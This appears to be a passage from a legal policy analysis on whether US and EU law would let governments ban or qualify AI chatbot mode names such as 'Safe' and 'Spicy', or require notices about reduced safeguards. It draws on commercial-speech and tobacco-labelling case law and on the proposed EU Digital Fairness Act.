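*Pearson v. Shalala* (1999) is the main obstacle to banning a word that might mislead. Two supplement sellers wanted to make four health claims, including one that antioxidant vitamins may reduce the risk of certain cancers. The FDA refused to allow them because scientists did not sufficiently agree on the claims. According to LexPlug's *Pearson v. Shalala*, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the agency could not ban potentially misleading claims without considering less restrictive options such as disclaimers. In a later order, the D.C. Circuit (1999) stressed that the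 government had not asserted that the supplements threatened anyone's health or safety.

This preference for disclaimers is like the FTC's preference for qualifiers, but it comes from the Constitution, so an agency could not avoid it by adopting a new regulation. The court left room for a ban if the government could show that disclaimers would bewilder consumers and fail to correct the deception. An experiment comparing "Spicy" with and without an explanation could provide that evidence.

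Disclaimers can also lead to years of argument over wording. According to a letter from the FDA to the sellers' lawyer, another judge told the agency in 2001 to draft one or more "short, succinct, and accurate" disclaimers for one of the claims, and suggested three.

### Cigarettes again

Tobacco companies challenged the 2009 US statute that restricts "light", "mild" and other claims of reduced risk. In *Discount Tobacco* (2012), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld those limits. The court answered the charge of censorship by saying that the government wasn't worried about the public becoming "overly informed", as quoted in *6th Circuit Approves Cigarette Warning Labels and Suppression of Risk Information*, a critical commentary.

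The same court struck down a ban on colour and images in most tobacco advertising because it was too broad. Tobacco Control Laws' *Discount Tobacco City & Lottery v. United States of America* (2012) notes that the court indicated it would accept a ban limited to media and situations where the government had shown an effect on children. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2013. By the same reasoning, a state rule keeping a chilli pepper icon off teenagers' accounts would be more likely to survive a court challenge than a rule banning it everywhere.

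*Pearson* and *Discount Tobacco* reached different results, but they are compatible. In 2019, the D.C. Circuit, which had decided *Pearson*, upheld the tobacco statute's reduced-risk rule for e-cigarettes. Tobacco differs from vitamins because it is dangerous and addictive, and the industry had a long record of misleading smokers with reduced-risk claims. AI modes fall somewhere between the two, because the government could point to serious harms from some modes but not to decades of deception through their names.

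### A ban on "Safe" for an untested mode

Suppose a state barred companies from naming a chatbot mode "Safe" unless an independent test had shown that it met a published standard. A court would first ask whether the name is misleading. The state would argue that it is, because "Safe" implies that someone has checked the mode. If the court agreed that the word always misleads on an untested mode, the company would lose on that question alone.

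The court might disagree, because an untested mode could turn out to be safe. The ban would then have to pass the rest of the *Central Hudson* test. Protecting children and distressed users is clearly a substantial interest. To show that the ban would help, the state could offer a survey in which parents trusted "Safe Mode" more than the same mode under a neutral name.

The company would probably cite the British and American cigarette studies, which found little lasting change in beliefs after the bans on "light" and "mild". The state could reply that smokers had decades to learn what "light" meant, and that smoother smoke continued to reinforce their beliefs after the bans. Courts sometimes accept common sense in place of a study, which would help the state.

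On the fourth question, the company would propose a disclaimer, as in *Pearson*. "Safe (not independently tested)" makes sense, so a court might prefer it to a ban. The state would need evidence that parents overlook the words in brackets or don't understand them. The state's case would be much stronger if the mode had failed the test, because "Safe (failed safety test)" contradicts itself and the name would probably be false.

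The state could improve the rule's chances in court by limiting it to products that children use and exempting the older computing sense of "safe mode". It should also let companies use the word "safe" for modes that pass an approved test, and make sure such a test is available. If the state never approved one, the rule would in effect ban the word even for modes that deserved it.

### A ban on "Spicy"

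A ban on the name "Spicy" would be hard to defend, because the name is roughly accurate for a mode that generates sexual content, and such content is generally legal for adults. Even if a survey showed that the name misled many people, a court would probably prefer a qualifier to a ban.

The state could argue instead that the name attracts teenagers, which is a serious concern. But the state would have to show that removing the name makes a real difference, and the company could switch to "Bold" the same day.

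The Supreme Court has been skeptical of rules with gaps like this. In *Rubin v. Coors Brewing* (1995), it struck down a federal ban on printing alcohol content on beer labels. The government feared that brewers would compete to sell the strongest beer, much as a state might fear that AI companies would compete to offer the least restricted chatbot. The Court accepted that concern but found the rules irrational, partly because brewers could still signal a strong beer by calling it "malt liquor".

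In 1998, another appeals court considered New York's ban on a beer label that showed a frog making an obscene gesture. The state wanted to protect children from vulgarity, but children see so much of it elsewhere that removing one label would hardly have helped.

A state that banned "Spicy" for being flippant or vulgar would also face the objection that it was discriminating between viewpoints. In *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), the Supreme Court struck down a rule against registering "immoral or scandalous" trademarks for that reason. The case concerned registration rather than use, but a ban on using the word would be harsher.

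An effective age check would protect teenagers more directly than a ban on the name, and the Supreme Court has made such checks easier to require. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law that makes many pornographic websites verify their visitors' ages. That ruling also weakens the case for banning the name, since a judge would ask why the state hadn't tried an age check first.

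### A line that reads "this mode applies fewer safeguards"

The third rule would require those five words beside the name of any permissive mode. The company could keep the name, so a court would probably apply *Zauderer*. Unlike the abortion notice in *NIFLA*, this one would describe the company's own product. It is also short, and the state would not have to prove that it changes behaviour.

The company's best objection would be that the line is not always factual and uncontroversial. It plainly is both for bypassPermissions in Claude Code, which skips nearly every approval prompt. But auto mode replaces the user's approval with a second model's review, and Anthropic could reasonably dispute that this means fewer safeguards.

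The line also implies a comparison without saying what the mode is being compared to. A more specific line, such as "Includes nudity. Does not show helpline messages", would be easier to defend and would tell users more. If the state kept the general wording, it could define "safeguards" by a published test.

Courts do reject warnings that go beyond established facts. The Texas age-check law required pornographic websites to display health warnings, including a claim that pornography is proven to harm brain development. In 2024 an appeals court allowed the age checks but blocked the warnings because they were neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. Any warning a state requires should therefore describe what a mode does and leave out contested claims about its effects on people.

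The size of a required notice also matters. San Francisco once required warnings about sugary drinks to cover 20% of certain advertisements. In 2019, an appeals court blocked the requirement, noting evidence that a warning half that size might work as well. On a phone, even a one-line notice could crowd out the mode's name, so the state should test how large the notice needs to be. The state would also need some evidence that users misunderstand the modes, since *NIFLA* does not allow a notice that addresses a purely hypothetical problem.

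The table compares the three rules. The last two columns are predictions, and the details of each rule could change them.

| Rule | Main difficulty in the US | Likely result in the US | Likely position in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "Safe" for untested modes | Showing that a disclaimer would not be enough | Could survive if narrow and backed by evidence | Authorities can already demand proof of the claim |
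| No "Spicy" | The name is roughly accurate and easy to replace | Probably fails | Hard to justify as consumer protection |
| "This mode applies fewer safeguards" | Keeping the line factual and uncontroversial | Probably survives for clear cases | Probably allowed if EU lawmakers adopt it |

Requiring a line about safeguards is the strongest rule legally because it adds information without changing the company's own words. It may not be the most effective rule, since warnings about flattery lowered people's trust in a chatbot without clearly reducing its influence, and a line about safeguards might work no better.

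### AI laws in court

Recent rulings on AI laws have mostly concerned elections and harmful output, so they offer only indirect guidance on mode names. In September 2026, a federal judge blocked, on free speech grounds, a Montana law against undisclosed AI in political advertisements (Charles, 2026, *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes*). Manney (2026), in *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*, explains that the judge was concerned about viewpoint discrimination. Both articles appeared in conservative outlets sympathetic to the challenge. Political speech has the strongest protection, so the ruling is weak evidence of how courts would treat a label on a chatbot's settings page.

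The judge who blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes in October 2024 objected that the label it required would have filled the whole screen of one parody video.

xAI has had less success against a conduct rule. It sued in July 2026 to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology. The technology news site Techdirt condemned such apps but considered the law far too broad and xAI's free speech case a good one. The judge refused to block the law, finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests heavily favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. Techdirt then criticised him for holding it against xAI that the company had waited almost three months to sue. A ruling at that stage decides only whether a law can operate while the case continues, and xAI could still win.

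Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to decide at an early stage that Character.AI's output was speech, in a case brought by the mother of a teenager who had died by suicide. If courts decide that it is protected, some conduct rules will be harder to defend than naming rules. A ban on all sexual fiction in chatbots would restrict lawful expression for adults, while a rule about the name "Safe" would restrict only a commercial claim. Bans on child sexual abuse material would be much easier to defend, because the Constitution doesn't protect that material.

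### Whether Congress could override a state rule

Even if a state naming rule survived in court, Congress could override it with a federal statute. Republicans have tried several times to get Congress to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, described a renewed attempt that November.

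In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

The most relevant bill for mode names may be a bipartisan draft from June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the state laws the draft would override as those "related to AI development". A mode's name seems to be a matter of marketing, not development, so the bill might not override a state naming rule. It would be more likely to override a rule that required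 companies to test the model before calling a mode "Safe". News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that by late September, Congress looked unlikely to act before the November elections.

States could reduce this risk by relying on general consumer law, which applies to misleading names for any product. A federal statute that overrode only AI-specific rules might leave that law in place. Scribner (2026), in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*, points out that states can already limit AI products in several ways, such as by deciding who may use them. But a state that relies on general law has to prove deception case by case. California's AB 489 makes that easier for medical titles, but because it is a law about AI, it is more exposed to a federal override.

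### The average consumer in Europe

In the EU, the main law on misleading names is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It prohibits practices that deceive, or are likely to deceive, the average consumer into a decision they would not otherwise have made. Accurate information can still be misleading because of its overall presentation. The average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", and judges apply this as a legal standard rather than a statistical one.

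If a practice mainly affects an identifiable group that is vulnerable because of a trait such as age, and the company could have foreseen this, judges consider the average member of that group instead. A name aimed at 13-year-olds therefore has to be clear to the average 13-year-old. The directive allows obvious exaggeration, so "Unhinged" would probably be as safe from a deception case in Europe as in the United States.

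Several rulings by the EU's Court of Justice show how judges apply the average-consumer standard to names, although they interpreted other laws:

- In 1994, the Court rejected a German ban on the cosmetics name "Clinique". A private association against unfair competition had argued that the name suggested medicinal properties, but shops did not sell the products as medicines, and the name did not mislead buyers in other countries.
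- In 2000, it considered a skin cream with "lifting" in its name. It doubted that the average consumer would expect a permanent effect, but left the decision to the German court, which could commission a survey.
- In 2015, it ruled that a fruit tea with pictures of raspberries and vanilla flowers could be misleading if it contained neither, even with an accurate list of ingredients on the box.

The tea ruling is the most useful for AI modes because it means that accurate details elsewhere don't always correct a misleading first impression. A company that called a mode "Safe" could not rely on a help page listing what the filter misses. The Clinique ruling would help a company that called a wellness persona "Clinic" and made no other medical claim, but it would help much less if the persona offered a diagnosis.

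European authorities also have an advantage over a US state in a case about "Safe", because the directive lets them require a company to prove its factual claims and treat a claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. "Spicy" would be harder to challenge. The directive doesn't regulate taste or decency, and because it harmonises the rules across the EU, a single country generally can't ban a name outright to stop consumers being misled, though it could still regulate to protect health, safety or decency. The directive covers only sales to consumers, so it would not normally apply to a coding agent that a company buys for its developers.

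### The Court of Justice on "light" and "mild"

The EU banned "light" and "mild" through a separate law on tobacco, and cigarette companies challenged it before the ban took effect. Japan Tobacco, whose brands included "Mild Seven", joined the case. The Court of Justice upheld the ban in December 2002 (case C-491/01).

The Court reasoned that these words could mislead smokers because harm depends on how much tar a person inhales, not only on the amount measured in the cigarette. It considered whether lawmakers could have regulated the words instead, for instance by tying them to measured tar levels, but decided this would not have given smokers objective information. The companies also argued that the ban took away their trademarks. The Court replied that they could still distinguish their products with other signs, and the companies later used gold and silver packs to do so.

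A US court would have spent more time on whether a disclaimer was enough. The Court of Justice generally asks whether a measure is proportionate, and gives lawmakers wide discretion on complex health questions. In 2016, it went further and upheld a tobacco law that prohibits certain statements on packs even when they are accurate. EU lawmakers could try the same reasoning to ban "Spicy", but tobacco is unusually harmful, and a ban on an accurate name for lawful entertainment would be much harder to call proportionate. A ban on "Safe" for untested modes is closer to the 2002 case because it targets a reassurance that users can't check.

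### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and EU governments have yet to take positions. If they adopt it, the rules would not apply until 12 months after it enters into force.

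The proposal does not appear to specifically regulate the names of AI modes, but several provisions could affect them. One prohibits companies from designing interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, which could cover a misleading label on a settings button. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would explicitly count continuing to use a service as a consumer decision. An authority could then act against a name that only kept existing users in a mode, without showing that anyone had bought anything.

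The definition of vulnerability would also change to include a serious "misfortune or circumstance" that impairs a person's judgment, which might help someone in crisis who relies on a persona called "Therapist". Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that ordinary loneliness or exhaustion can also change how people respond to commercial pressure. The word "gravity" in the proposed test might exclude many people who are lonely or exhausted.

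In another provision, the Commission would prescribe exact words, requiring influencers to label each paid post as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". Influencers also could not present a product as suitable for minors when it isn't, so one who promoted a "Kids Mode" that let unsuitable content through might break the rule. The company that named the mode would be subject to the general ban on misleading practices. For the most serious cross-border cases, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

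The proposal would also require companies to let users turn off features that encourage compulsive use, including certain AI interactions. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that this leaves too much to users, and that the Commission considered and rejected turning such features off by default. If the provision becomes law, chatbot companies will have more settings to name. A company that wants people to leave a feature on could call the alternative "Limited" or "Basic", and the ban on manipulative design might be the only part of the act that applies to that name.
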